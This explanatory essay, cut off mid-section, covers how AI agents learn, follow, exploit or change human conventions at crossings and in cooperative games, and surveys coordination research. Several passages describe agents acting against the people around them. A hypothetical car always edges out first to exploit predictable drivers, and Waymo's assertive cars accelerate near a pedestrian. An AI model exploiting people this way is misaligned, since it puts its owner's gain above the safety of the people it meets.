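# How AI Agents Should Behave Among People Who Follow Different, Fallible Conventions

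## What are conventions, and what can an AI agent do about them?

A convention is a regularity that people keep to because others do, where another regularity would have served as well or better. Driving on the right is a standard example. AI agents, meaning programs that respond to a situation without a person directing each step, now work in many places where people rely on conventions: they drive cars, trade shares, set prices and post in online forums. A setting where machines and people act side by side and affect one another is called mixed autonomy. City streets are the most visible case. In November 2026, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One of the faults was that the cars did not stay stopped when police officers signalled to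 them by hand.

In an early test in 2009, one of Google's self-driving cars could not get through a four-way stop, a crossing with a stop sign on every approach. The car waited for the other drivers to stop completely and let it go, but they kept creeping forward to gain an edge, according to The Irish Times' *Crashes not the fault of the driverless car, says Google* (2015). Google later changed the program so that the car also creeps forward to claim its turn, while checking whether the others are giving way.

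### Written rule, convention and social norm

The written rule at such a crossing is that every driver must come to a full stop, cars cross in the order in which they arrived, and in a conflict the car on the right goes first. *Compliance with Legal Regulations* reports Feest's observations of cars at three stop signs in Berkeley, California, in the 1960s. Of 169 drivers who met no cross traffic, 15% stopped fully and 58% rolled through very slowly. Of 72 who did meet cross traffic, 78% stopped. Most of these drivers, then, came to a full stop only when there was another car. Drivers with a passenger stopped fully more often than those alone (21% against 10%), which Feest read as a measure of social pressure. The police took little interest, and only 617 of the 22,158 citations they issued for moving violations in Berkeley in 1966 concerned stop signs. Feest admitted that three arbitrarily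 chosen crossings are a thin sample, but the gap between rule and practice is too wide to be a sampling accident.

Is the rolling stop a convention? The philosopher David Lewis gave the definition from which most later work starts in his 1969 book *Convention*. He had in mind coordination problems, situations in which people can match their actions in several ways and care more about matching than about which way they pick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) uses the example of two people who want to have dinner together and would be equally happy at either of two restaurants. In Lewis's final version, a regularity R in a recurring situation is a convention of a population if the following things hold in almost every instance, and it is common knowledge that they hold (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on):

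- almost everyone conforms to R;
- almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform;
- almost everyone has about the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions;
- almost everyone prefers that any one more person conform, provided that almost everyone does;
- almost everyone would prefer the same of some rival regularity, incompatible with R, if almost everyone followed that one.

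The fourth condition keeps a convention going. In game theory, a convention is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that anyone who deviates alone ends up worse off. The last condition makes the convention arbitrary, since an alternative would have sustained itself equally well. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected that people need not know that an alternative exists. An isolated society might believe that its language is the only possible one and still speak it by convention. The objection is somewhat relevant to AI, because an agent trained on data from many places may have encountered the alternative when the people around it have not.

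Rolling through an empty crossing is a habit that many drivers share, but it fails Lewis's test for a convention because each driver would do it whatever the others did. Creeping forward while others wait passes the test, because it works only if other drivers take it as a claim to the next turn, and a wave of the hand could do the same job. Google's car followed the written rule but did not account for the convention.

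Agents that learn together develop conventions of their own. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) applied Lewis's notion of convention to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and depend on their partners' hints. For each card played, they calculated the chance of failure from the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. People from a community that teaches its own system of hints failed 26 percentage points less often than this calculation predicts. For agents at the most convention-reliant of five levels of training, the difference was about 22 points. Helpful choice of hints can explain some of the difference, but much of it plausibly comes from meanings that partners share beyond the rules of the game. Players who rely on such meanings tend to score lower with unfamiliar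 partners.

Social norms often require people to give something up, by sharing, reciprocating or waiting, whereas conventions are compatible with self-interest, as the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). The book's first chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, gives the standard definition of a social norm. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies to the situation, and prefer to follow it only when they believe two things. The first is that enough others follow it (empirical expectations). The second is that enough others expect them to follow it, and may be ready to punish them if they don't (normative expectations).

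Conventions can become norms when breaking them harms other people. A driver who invents his own traffic rules endangers others, so people want everyone to comply and condemn those who don't, whereas nobody blames a stock-exchange trader who invents her own hand signals, because she harms only herself. On the road, convention, norm and law can all apply to the same behaviour, and they do not always agree. *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles*, by ethnographers who worked on Nissan's autonomous car, describes an example called piggybacking, in which a driver goes through a crossing out of turn while a car that has priority blocks whoever should go next. Piggybacking breaks the legal order of crossing, but other drivers accept it. A decade later, Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, described something very similar in San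 Francisco, where a Waymo at a four-way stop set off together with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn. Whether an agent may break the law wherever people customarily do is a separate question.

The distinction between social and moral norms also matters for a machine that learns by copying. Social norms are conditional, and Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, points out that "nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues. Moral norms are not conditional in this way, so "all my fellow soldiers did it" does not excuse an atrocity. An agent guided by common practice therefore has an acceptable defence for breaking a social norm but not for breaking a moral one, and it cannot work out which kind of norm it faces from data on what people do.

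### A better convention that nobody uses

A small game illustrates the central difficulty. An agent and a person each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the person's.

| | Person plays A | Person plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent plays B** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both players choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B, but everyone prefers the second. Suppose everybody in a town plays A, and an agent arrives that plays B because its designers have correctly worked out that B is the better convention. In its first ten meetings the agent earns nothing, whereas playing A would have earned it 20. Each of the ten people it meets also loses the 2 they would have earned with an ordinary neighbour. Playing the better convention has therefore left the agent and everyone it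 met worse off. The result would be different if enough other people played B.

Google's car at the four-way stop was in roughly this position. A town where every driver stopped fully and crossed in strict order might well be safer, but a single car that drives as if it were in that town gets stuck at the line.

### Three ways in which people are fallible

People who follow conventions make different kinds of mistakes, and an agent that treats every kind the same way will respond badly to at least some of them.

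People sometimes break a convention by mistake, even though they know it and mean to follow it. Bicchieri's definition allows for occasional lapses even among committed followers of a norm. In the game above, suppose a person who always plays A plays B once by mistake. Both players get 0 for that round. If the agent concludes that the person has changed habits and plays B next time, they will fail to match again. The sensible response to a slip is to keep following the convention and, on a road, to leave enough room that the mistake hurts nobody.

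Sometimes people follow a poor convention perfectly, as in the town that plays A. Nobody has made an error that an agent could correct or allow for, and a single agent gains nothing by acting on its better knowledge. Any remedy would have to reach many people at about the same time.

The worst case is a convention that benefits the people who follow it but harms someone else. Suppose a bystander loses 5 whenever two players both choose A. Each player gains 2, so the three together lose 1, but neither player has a reason to stop. Bicchieri's historical example is footbinding in China, which spread until it became a condition of marriage. Families that refused to bind their daughters' feet faced ostracism, and the girls who were injured had not made the choice. An agent that conforms to such a practice adds to the harm. It has to consider the bystander, whose payoff is not in the table, and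 may have to give up the 2 it would gain by conforming.

It is hard for an outsider to tell these apart. Bicchieri describes norms that most people privately dislike but follow because each believes the others approve, so even universal compliance is weak evidence that people want the norm. Machines can also mistake a habit for an error. On a 2015 test ride described in The Irish Times, Google's car detected an oncoming vehicle approaching a red light faster than its software classed as safe, and jerked to the right in case of a collision. The other driver was braking late, as drivers often do, and stopped in time.

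### Who moves first

In the game of A and B, both players choose at once, but many real encounters have an order, and the order changes what an agent can achieve. In a leader-follower game (also called a Stackelberg game), one side commits to a course of action first, and the other sees this and responds. The leader picks its move by working out the follower's best reply to each option.

Suppose two cars meet at a crossing. The driver who crosses first gets 2 points and the one who crosses second gets 1. Both get 0 if both wait or both go, although a crash would be far worse than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia works through the same payoffs for two diners who prefer different restaurants. If the two drivers choose independently at random, in the proportions that leave neither with a reason to change, each can expect only two-thirds of a point, because they so often fail to coordinate. If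 they let a coin toss decide who goes first, each averages one and a half points. Crossing in order of arrival has much the same effect, because over many crossings every driver goes first about half the time.

Now suppose one of the cars is an agent that always edges out early and visibly. The person in the other car does best to wait, since waiting earns 1 and going earns 0. The agent gets 2 at every crossing and the person gets 1. The total is still 3, but the person now always goes second.

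The same power can benefit both the agent and the person. In the game of A and B, if the agent can show that it has committed to B before the person chooses, the person's best reply is B and both earn 3. The lone agent in the town of A-players failed because people chose by habit, before they had any sign of what it would do. Leading works only if the person notices the commitment, believes it and has time to respond. The agent also needs to predict that response fairly well, and this prediction is part of what researchers call its human model.

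### Defer, exploit or change

An agent among people with settled habits has broadly three options. It can defer by doing as the locals do, whether that means playing A, creeping forward at the stop, or taking its turn when the others would expect it to. Google's car in 2009 was extremely cautious but did not defer in this sense, because it followed the vehicle code while the people around it followed something else. The agent can also exploit people's predictability for its own ends, as the car that always edges out first does. This is possible at the crossing but not in the game of A and B, where the players' interests coincide. Or it can try to change what people do, by committing first, by acting together with many other agents, or by giving people something new to respond to. Nissan's researchers tried the last of these with a strip of lights that shows pedestrians what the car is about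 to do, which is useful only once people have learned to read it.

Engineers have long disagreed about whether self-driving cars or human drivers should adapt. In 2015 Dmitri Dolgov, then head of software for Google's cars, said human drivers needed to be "less idiotic". Donald Norman, who directed a design laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, thought the cars had to learn some aggression, and that "the right amount depends on the culture".

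Which course looks best depends largely on whose interests the agent serves. An agent that works only for its owner should go first at every crossing where it safely can. If it works for the people it meets, it should always wait, even though this delays its passenger and the cars queued behind. If it counts everyone affected equally, the best choice depends on who else is at the crossing, because the two drivers' payoffs add up to 3 whichever of them goes first.

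Waymo has had to make this choice in public. For years its cars were the most deferential on the road in San Francisco, and then the company set out to make them "confidently assertive". One regular rider told Bindley that she now takes them downtown. She used to avoid doing so because the cars were not agile enough, and she had once sat in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car. But another Waymo startled Marc Schreiber at a crosswalk when it began to accelerate as soon as he had barely cleared the front of it. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said that the company needed the new style to expand in so busy a city, and that cars that are too passive disrupt the traffic around them. Those reasons concern the company, its customers and other drivers, but not pedestrians like Schreiber.

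## How can an agent tell which convention a person follows?

An agent has to predict what people will do before it can defer to them, exploit them or try to change them, and people who follow different conventions act differently in the same situation. An agent can learn people's conventions before it meets anyone, from records of human behaviour or a written description, or infer them during an interaction from what the other person does. Much of the evidence comes from games, where researchers can swap an agent's partner and measure how far the score drops.

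### Why self-play fails with strangers

Agents that play games well usually learn by self-play, which means practising with copies of themselves. Chess, Go and poker programs reached superhuman strength this way. In a balanced two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, self-play that converges reaches a strategy that does not lose on average against any opponent. This guarantee disappears when players have to cooperate. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that even unlimited computing power would not restore it, because there may be any number of ways to cooperate and people use only a few of them. For example, an agent that learned to communicate by practising only with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

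Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without communicating, and both get 1 point if they pull the same one. An agent trained in self-play soon settles on a convention, say pulling the fourth lever, and earns 1 point every time it plays with a copy of itself. A second agent trained the same way may settle on the seventh, a convention it shares only with its own copies. Nothing in the game favours one lever over another, so two such agents match only about one time in ten.

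Two scores make this measurable. Write J(a, b) for the total reward that two players can expect to earn together when a takes the first role and b the second:

J(a, b) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number up to 1, sets how much later rewards count. If training run i produces the players aᵢ and bᵢ, its self-play return is

SP(i) = J(aᵢ, bᵢ)

and the cross-play return of runs i and j averages the two ways of mixing their players:

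XP(i, j) = ½ [J(aᵢ, bⱼ) + J(aⱼ, bᵢ)]

Self-play training improves an agent's score with the partners it trains with, but does not optimize its score with agents from separate training runs. Pairing agents from separate runs is called cross-play. Researchers use it as an easy first test of zero-shot coordination, the ability to cooperate well with a new partner at the first meeting. If agents trained by the same method cannot work with one another, they are unlikely to work with people.

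In the game Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points for each dish they deliver. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version in which some cooks cannot see which recipe is due. In a layout called Demo Cook Simple, the cook who knows the recipe can show it only through its actions, such as what it puts in the pot. Agents trained by plain self-play scored 172 on average with their own training partners and 36 with partners from other training runs. In another layout, Test Time Simple, the average fell from 145 to −81, because wrong dishes lose points. Replays showed that the agents had settled on signals such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With an unfamiliar partner, they stalled or repeatedly delivered the wrong dish.

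Conventions explain only part of the drop. A partner with slightly different timing or routes can also bring an agent into situations it never met in training. Gessler and colleagues tested this by starting training games from situations that had come up between different agents, while each agent still trained only with its own copies. In Demo Cook Simple, this change alone raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112, so more than half of the loss had come from unfamiliar situations. In Test Time Simple, the score rose only to −55. In the original Overcooked, long used to test coordination with people, the same change closed between 40% and 87% of the gap on the three layouts where agents from different runs had struggled. An agent that fails with a person may therefore need wider experience more than better knowledge of conventions, and the score alone does not show which it needs.

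### Learning from a little human data

The most direct remedy is to show the agent what the locals do. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, add a small set D of observations to self-play. Each observation records a situation s and the action a that a member of the group took in it. The agent then learns a policy π, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, by maximising

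J(π) + λ · Σ log π(a | s), summed over the observations in D

The first term is the reward earned in self-play. The second term, weighted by λ, grows as the policy gives more probability to the actions the group took.

In one traffic game, ten agents drive around a grid to reach goals. They see only what is nearby and lose 5 points when they hit one another. Over 20 training runs, self-play alone produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. Twenty observations, two for each driver, were enough to guide training to the existing group's side, but far too few for an agent to learn to drive by copying alone. So few observations can be enough because self-play teaches the agent how to drive, and the observations only have to indicate which side to drive on.

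An agent can also use data to learn a convention that it would miss in self-play. In another game, two agents can each collect plants for 1 point or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Ordinary self-play never produced a pair that hunted, because an agent scores nothing by hunting until its partner hunts too. Agents given a moderate number of observations of hunters often learned to join in. The group's convention was better than the one a newcomer would have learned through self-play, the reverse of the town where everybody plays A.

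The method assumes that the group already has a stable convention and that each member's behaviour is a best reply to the others'. People on a real road make mistakes, and they may not all follow the same convention. The "locals" in these experiments were programs, which behave more consistently than people.

### Staying close to human play

With enough records of human play, an agent could imitate people. Imitation picks up their conventions but loses some of their skill. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that a chess program trained to imitate players rated between 1900 and 1999 plays hundreds of rating points below them. Search, in which a program looks ahead and compares the consequences of its moves, makes play stronger but can lead to moves that people find hard to understand. The paper gives the four-way stop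 as one reason to want both strength and human likeness, because a self-driving car there should follow the existing human convention rather than its own solution.

Their method starts from a model of human play, τ, which gives the probability that a person would choose each action. The agent then chooses its policy π to maximise

u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

where u is the expected reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's policy departs from the human one. It is the average of log(π(a)/τ(a)) over the actions that the agent takes, and it is zero if the two policies are identical. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the reward to expect from that action.

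To see what λ does, suppose that people in some situation wait 90% of the time and go 10% of the time, and going is worth 1 point more. The agent goes about 23% of the time with λ = 1 and about 86% of the time with λ = 0.25. It never takes an action that people never take, however many points that action would be worth. The agent can therefore choose better than people do among the things they do, but has little room to invent a convention of its own.

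Bakhtin and colleagues developed this idea for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory and need one another's support to advance. In the version they used, players communicate only through their moves. An earlier agent, DORA, learned by self-play without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version of the game but did badly in the full game among human-like players. The new agent, Diplodocus, models the other players as a mixture of types with different values of λ, some close to human habit and others more calculating. It plays with a low λ itself, looking for a good reply to the human-like play it expects.

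The researchers then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. In each game, one agent played with six people, and all players were anonymous. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. Tests against so many real people are rare in this research, and the result shows that an agent can fit in with human conventions and still outplay the people who follow them. However, Diplomacy rewards winning, so a high score does not mean that the agent made the other players better off. The method also needs a large record of human play, and an agent anchored to records from one city would follow that city's habits in other cities.

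### Training with varied partners

Researchers without records of human behavior can train an agent with many different partners, hoping that people will resemble some of them. In a common version called fictitious co-play, they train a population of self-play agents and keep copies from earlier in training to stand in for less skilled partners. They then train a new agent to do well with all of these partners.

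Having many training partners does not guarantee variety among them. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a task in which four agents start at the centre of a five-by-five grid and must reach four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Plain self-play agents scored 990 with their own copies but 77 with agents from other runs, and fictitious co-play raised the score with agents from other runs only to 236. Their proposed method penalises the training partners for entering certain states, which pushes them to divide the goals differently. The main agent trains with these partners and with its own copies, without knowing which states carry the penalty. It scored 982 with its own copies and 957 with agents from other runs.

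Kang and colleagues also report good results with human partners in the original Overcooked, although much of the difficulty there comes from unfamiliar situations. In Demo Cook Simple, where conventions matter more, fictitious co-play had a cross-play score of 1, which was worse than self-play. Gessler and colleagues think a larger population might have helped. A more basic worry is that an algorithm can generate endless different conventions without ever producing the ones people use.

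### Avoiding arbitrary conventions

Other-Play takes the opposite approach and trains agents not to depend on choices that a stranger would have no reason to share. The agent still practises with a copy of itself, but the training program shuffles the copy's labels, so that "the fourth lever" means a different lever to each player. Formally, the agent maximises

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ in Φ

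where Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the rules and rewards of the game unchanged, and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after one of them.

Suppose one of the ten levers gives a reward of only 0.9. Agents trained with self-play would never choose it, because the others give 1. But the other nine are interchangeable, so two strangers who each pick one of them match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. An agent trained with Other-Play chooses the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that differs from the rest, and it earns 0.9 with every partner that reasons the same way.

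The card colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues shuffled them. Agents from a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their own training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs. Adding Other-Play raised the score with agents from other runs to 15.32, and also training the agents to predict which cards are safe to play raised it to 22.07. Twenty members of a board-game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, then each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent's team scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, though 45% of its games still ended early because the team made too many mistakes.

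Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries in advance, and nobody has such a list for a city street. Even with one, it can fail. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that Other-Play does not reliably choose between incompatible strategies that score equally well under its objective. The paper proves that a tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem, but zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

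The more serious objection to Other-Play is that people may already have a convention. If everybody in a town has always pulled the fourth lever, an Other-Play agent that arrives and pulls the 0.9 lever gets nothing. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) argues that people often settle on conventions through context and past dealings, even where a neutral solution exists. There is no neutral solution for which side of the road to drive on, so an agent has to know which side the locals use.

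### Reading less into what others do

Off-belief learning limits how much an agent infers from a partner's actions. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) train a first-level agent to choose each action as if everyone had moved at random so far and would play sensibly from now on. Random moves carry no hidden message, so the agent uses only the literal information they reveal. If a partner's hint shows that a card is green, the agent concludes that the card is green but does not infer that it is safe to play.

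One test game shows the advantage of the first-level agent. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a lamp without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. Self-play pairs learn to use the lamp as a code and score 10, but the lamp means "cat" in about half of the training runs and "dog" in the rest, so they average around zero with partners from other runs. The first-level agent removes the barrier and scores 5 with any other first-level agent.

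An agent that relies only on literal information misses useful signals, so the method adds inference back in steps. A level 2 agent interprets past moves as those of a level 1 player, a level 3 agent interprets them as those of a level 2 player, and so on. At a four-way stop, a level 1 driver would register only that another car had inched forward, while a level 2 driver could infer that the other driver meant to go, because a sensible driver wouldn't inch forward otherwise. In theory, each level has only one solution, so independent runs should arrive at the same conventions.

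In Hanabi, cross-play scores rose from 20.85 at level 1 to 23.76 at level 4. Scores with a program trained to imitate human players were lower, at 13.56 for level 1 and 16.76 for level 4, but well above Other-Play's 8.55 with the same program. The imitator's own weak play may explain some of the remaining shortfall. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their agents do not adapt to a partner during a game, which people commonly do.

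### What these agents miss

The levels of off-belief learning also provide a scale for comparing people with agents. Fukushima and Puphal use the term "convention gap" for the margin by which Hanabi players beat the literal odds. The gap was 26.2 percentage points for people and 21.7 for the agent at level 5, the highest level. The level 5 agent nevertheless averaged 24.16 points a game, compared with 18.52 for people, so the gap does not measure skill.

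In the situations where people and agents use the same conventions, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2. People beat the literal odds by more than the agents did when a hint pointed to a card other than the one it described. When people played a card right after their partner had given a colour hint about a different card, they beat the literal odds by 61.3 points, against 13.7 for the level 5 agent. In some of these cases, the card they played had received no hint at all. Based on the literal information alone, those plays had a 69.6% chance of failing, but only 5.7% failed. This pattern matches the finesse, a convention that the players' community teaches, in which a player hints about one card to get their partner to play another card from an agreed position in the hand.

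Off-belief learning may be unable to produce a finesse, because it builds every meaning from what a hint literally conveys about the cards, and extra levels do not seem to help. People also used conventions earlier, with a gap of 18.3 points in the first five turns, against 6.8 for the level 5 agent. Because people start with a shared system, a newcomer has little time to work it out from play. These players learn from published guides, so casual players probably rely on conventions less.

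A convention can also appear later than an observer expects. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped the level 5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the agents made many of the same plays a turn later. An observer who looked only for plays immediately after the hint would have concluded that the agents did not have the convention.

### Following conventions described in words

A finesse is hard to discover by trial and error but takes only a few sentences to explain. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether general coding agents (language models with tools for writing and running programs) can use such explanations. They first tested the agents without explanations. Each agent had two hours to write a program that would play a game well with partners from independent runs. The agent could test drafts only in self-play,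 and the finished program ran without further help from the model.

The table compares the results with those of earlier methods in Demo Cook Simple.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 172 | 36 |
| Self-play with more varied starting situations | 170 | 112 |
| Other-Play | 149 | 47 |
| Fictitious co-play | 22 | 1 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 198 | 191 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | 196 |

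Four leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic beat all these earlier methods' cross-play scores on all six layouts. Gessler and colleagues had expected that two of the layouts, where partners must establish signals during the game, would need fundamentally new methods. Programs written by different models also worked well together.

Greater ability does not by itself prevent private conventions. When Chirra and colleagues asked the models to maximise self-play scores instead, the more capable ones wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores. The models may also find it easier to coordinate with one another because they learned from similar text, which could make the same choices seem obvious to them. They probably did not just remember published solutions, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts and the agents also did well on two new ones.

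Knowing a convention helps an agent only to the extent that its partner follows it. For Hanabi, the researchers gave the agents a written description of the basic conventions that human players teach. With Will-Hanabi, a program that follows those conventions, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.87 points without the description and 20.25 with it, close to the 21.05 that Will-Hanabi scores with its own copy. The description also enabled them to carry out the finesse. An off-belief agent scored 5.19 with Will-Hanabi. When the partners were other bots, trained on records of human games, the description made no clear difference to Fable's programs, which scored 19.34 without it and 18.17 with it.

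A hybrid did best with both kinds of partner, scoring about 22 points. This neural network learned by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the actions of a coding agent's program. The method resembles human-regularised play but uses a written description instead of a record of human games.

All the human-style partners in this study were bots, and Chirra and colleagues caution against taking the results as evidence that agents can coordinate safely or effectively with people in real settings. Unlike a bot that follows the written conventions, a person may forget them halfway through a game or doubt whether a stranger knows them.

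### Working it out on the spot

On the road, nobody gives the agent a description of the approaching driver. It may know several conventions and have to infer which one applies. Suppose that an agent and a human driver approach the same gap between parked cars. Under one convention, a driver who slows is giving way. Under another, drivers slow only to check the gap and then go first. The agent considers the two equally likely beforehand. Drivers slow with probability 0.8 under the first convention and 0.3 under the second. This driver slows, and Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the first convention:

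(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

The agent should therefore be 73% confident that the driver will yield. Whether it should go depends on the stakes. Say that going first gains 5 if the driver yields and costs 100 if not, and that waiting is worth 0. If p is the probability that the driver yields, going is better than waiting only when

5p − 100(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 100/105, or about 95%

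At 73%, going would lose about 24 points on average, so the agent should wait even though the driver will probably yield.

More observations would help, and they can come from other drivers at the same spot, because a convention belongs to a group. Each driver who slows multiplies the odds in favour of the first convention by 8/3. After three drivers have slowed, the agent is 95.0% confident, just short of the 95.2% threshold, and after a fourth it is 98% confident. Local knowledge would also help. If the agent had known from the start that 90% of drivers in the area follow the first convention, seeing one driver slow would have made it 96% confident.

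People make mistakes, which limits how confidently an agent can predict what they will do. If drivers who follow the first convention still fail to yield 5% of the time, the probability that a driver will yield can never exceed 95%, however certain the agent is of the driver's convention. In that case, the agent should not proceed on this evidence alone.

The agent can, however, look for better evidence by acting. Suppose it creeps forward, as Google's car learned to do, and drivers stop completely in response 90% of the time under the first convention and 10% under the second. If this driver stops, the agent's confidence that the driver follows the first convention rises from 73% to 96%. Because the car is only creeping, it can still brake if the driver keeps coming.

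Sriraman and colleagues train agents to probe their partners in a similar way. They sort a population of self-play agents into conventions according to which agents score well together. They then train partners that can adapt to some of these conventions but not others. The final agent practises with these partners, so it has to find out which conventions each one can adapt to. It learns to steer the partner towards a better convention if the partner can follow, and to defer if not. In tests with partners that knew several conventions, it found the best available one more reliably than earlier methods did. Agents that train only with partners that cannot adapt learn to always defer, even when the partner's convention is poor.

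In these cooperative tasks, the players share a reward, so a probe that leads to a better convention benefits both. On a road, the other person bears part of the burden of a probe. A driver may have to brake because the agent crept forward, and a pedestrian cannot know that the agent is inching towards the crosswalk only to test what they will do.

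## Should an agent always give way to people?

A driver who has to brake because a machine crept forward might reasonably ask why it did not just wait. Giving way to everyone seems both safe and polite. The main alternatives are never giving way and conditional yielding, in which the agent goes first or gives way depending on what the other party does.

In the crossing game described earlier, an agent that always yields gets 1 point for crossing second if the person goes, but if the person also waits, neither moves and both get nothing. An agent that never yields gets 2 points for crossing first if the person waits, but crashes if the person goes. A conditional agent gets 2 points when the person waits and 1 when the person goes, as long as it finds out in time which the person is doing.

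### Three policies at a virtual crossing

*Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the three policies in a driving simulator. Fifty licensed drivers from New York City completed the study. Each wore a virtual reality headset and met a self-driving car 12 times, at four types of crossing without traffic lights. The car matched the driver's speed on the approach so that both arrived at about the same time.

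The never-yielding car then drove straight through. The always-yielding car slowed down and rolled towards the crossing at a low, steady speed. The conditional car used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers to decide whether to cross. As long as the network's output was against crossing, the car kept slowing down and checking again. After each encounter, drivers rated their hesitance, relaxation and stress on five-point scales.

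| Drivers' ratings of the conditional car | Compared with always yielding | Compared with never yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitance | 0.39 lower | no significant difference |
| Relaxation | 0.55 higher | 0.90 higher |
| Stress | 0.49 lower | 0.78 lower |

The car's policy explained about 18% of the variation in relaxation and 15% of the variation in stress that other factors did not account for, which is a fairly large effect for a study of this kind. For hesitance the figure was only 2.5%.

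Drivers found the never-yielding car the most stressful, and 20 of them called it aggressive. But they hesitated more with the car that always yielded. "I didn't know if I was supposed to go or not," one said. Another recalled meeting Waymos in San Francisco, where driver and car would both stop and wait for up to 30 seconds. Most people said little about the conditional car beyond that it was fine.

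However, the always-yielding car in this study kept rolling slowly instead of stopping to wait, and eventually crossed. The slow roll may have confused drivers more than the yielding did, and a car that stopped well short of the crossing might have done better. The study also reports how drivers felt, not how often they crashed or how long they took. Each driver met each policy only four times, in random order and in identical-looking cars, so they had little chance to learn which car would give way.

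The interviews may explain why a network trained on human driving seemed familiar. When asked how they decide who goes first, 46 of the 50 drivers mentioned the order of arrival and 36 mentioned which way the other car was turning. Only four mentioned the written rule that the car on the right goes first if both arrive together. Yang, Chang and colleagues expect the same network to do worse where drivers have different habits.

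### What successful encounters have in common

A network that copies human decisions also copies the bad ones. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, tried instead to work out what separates successful encounters from failures. They had 96 people play a computer game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approached the point where their straight paths crossed. Players pressed keys to speed up or slow down, and each round lasted about six seconds.

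Both players start each round with 50 points and lose about 17 for every second they spend changing speed, until the 50 are gone. Whoever crosses first gets another 50. If they collide, the vehicle's score for the round is −100 and the pedestrian's is −150. A pair together earns 50 to 150 points if they avoid a collision and loses 250 if they don't. The researchers recorded 3,456 rounds between two people.

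They then tested five language models, choosing small, fast ones because the task leaves little time to think. At 6,924 moments taken from the human games, a model took over one player for two seconds while the other player's recorded movements continued. A neural network trained on the human games estimated the probability of a collision and the probability that the model's player would cross first.

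Three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-4-Maverick) had a higher risk of collision than people but went first no more often. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite went first more often than people, but also at greater risk. GPT-5.4-Mini was safer than people but too timid. Telling the models to predict the other player's next move before choosing their own barely changed what they did. Telling them to fear collisions more than they wanted to cross made them safer, but they went first less often than people.

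The researchers sorted the human rounds by the two players' combined score and found three things that distinguished the good ones.

**The outcome soon became predictable.** The neural network gave a probability at each moment for each of three outcomes: pedestrian first, vehicle first, or collision. From these the researchers calculated the "game entropy", a measure of uncertainty:

h = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

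The entropy h is 1.58 if the three outcomes are equally likely, and 0.57 if one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each. Entropy fell quickly in the best rounds, but in collisions it stayed high until late. When entropy was summed over each round, a threshold of 5.27 separated most of the best rounds from the rest.

**One player pressed ahead and the other held back.** Psychologists use the term social value orientation for the weight that a person gives to someone else's payoff compared with their own, and express it as an angle. Here the researchers calculated it from movement:

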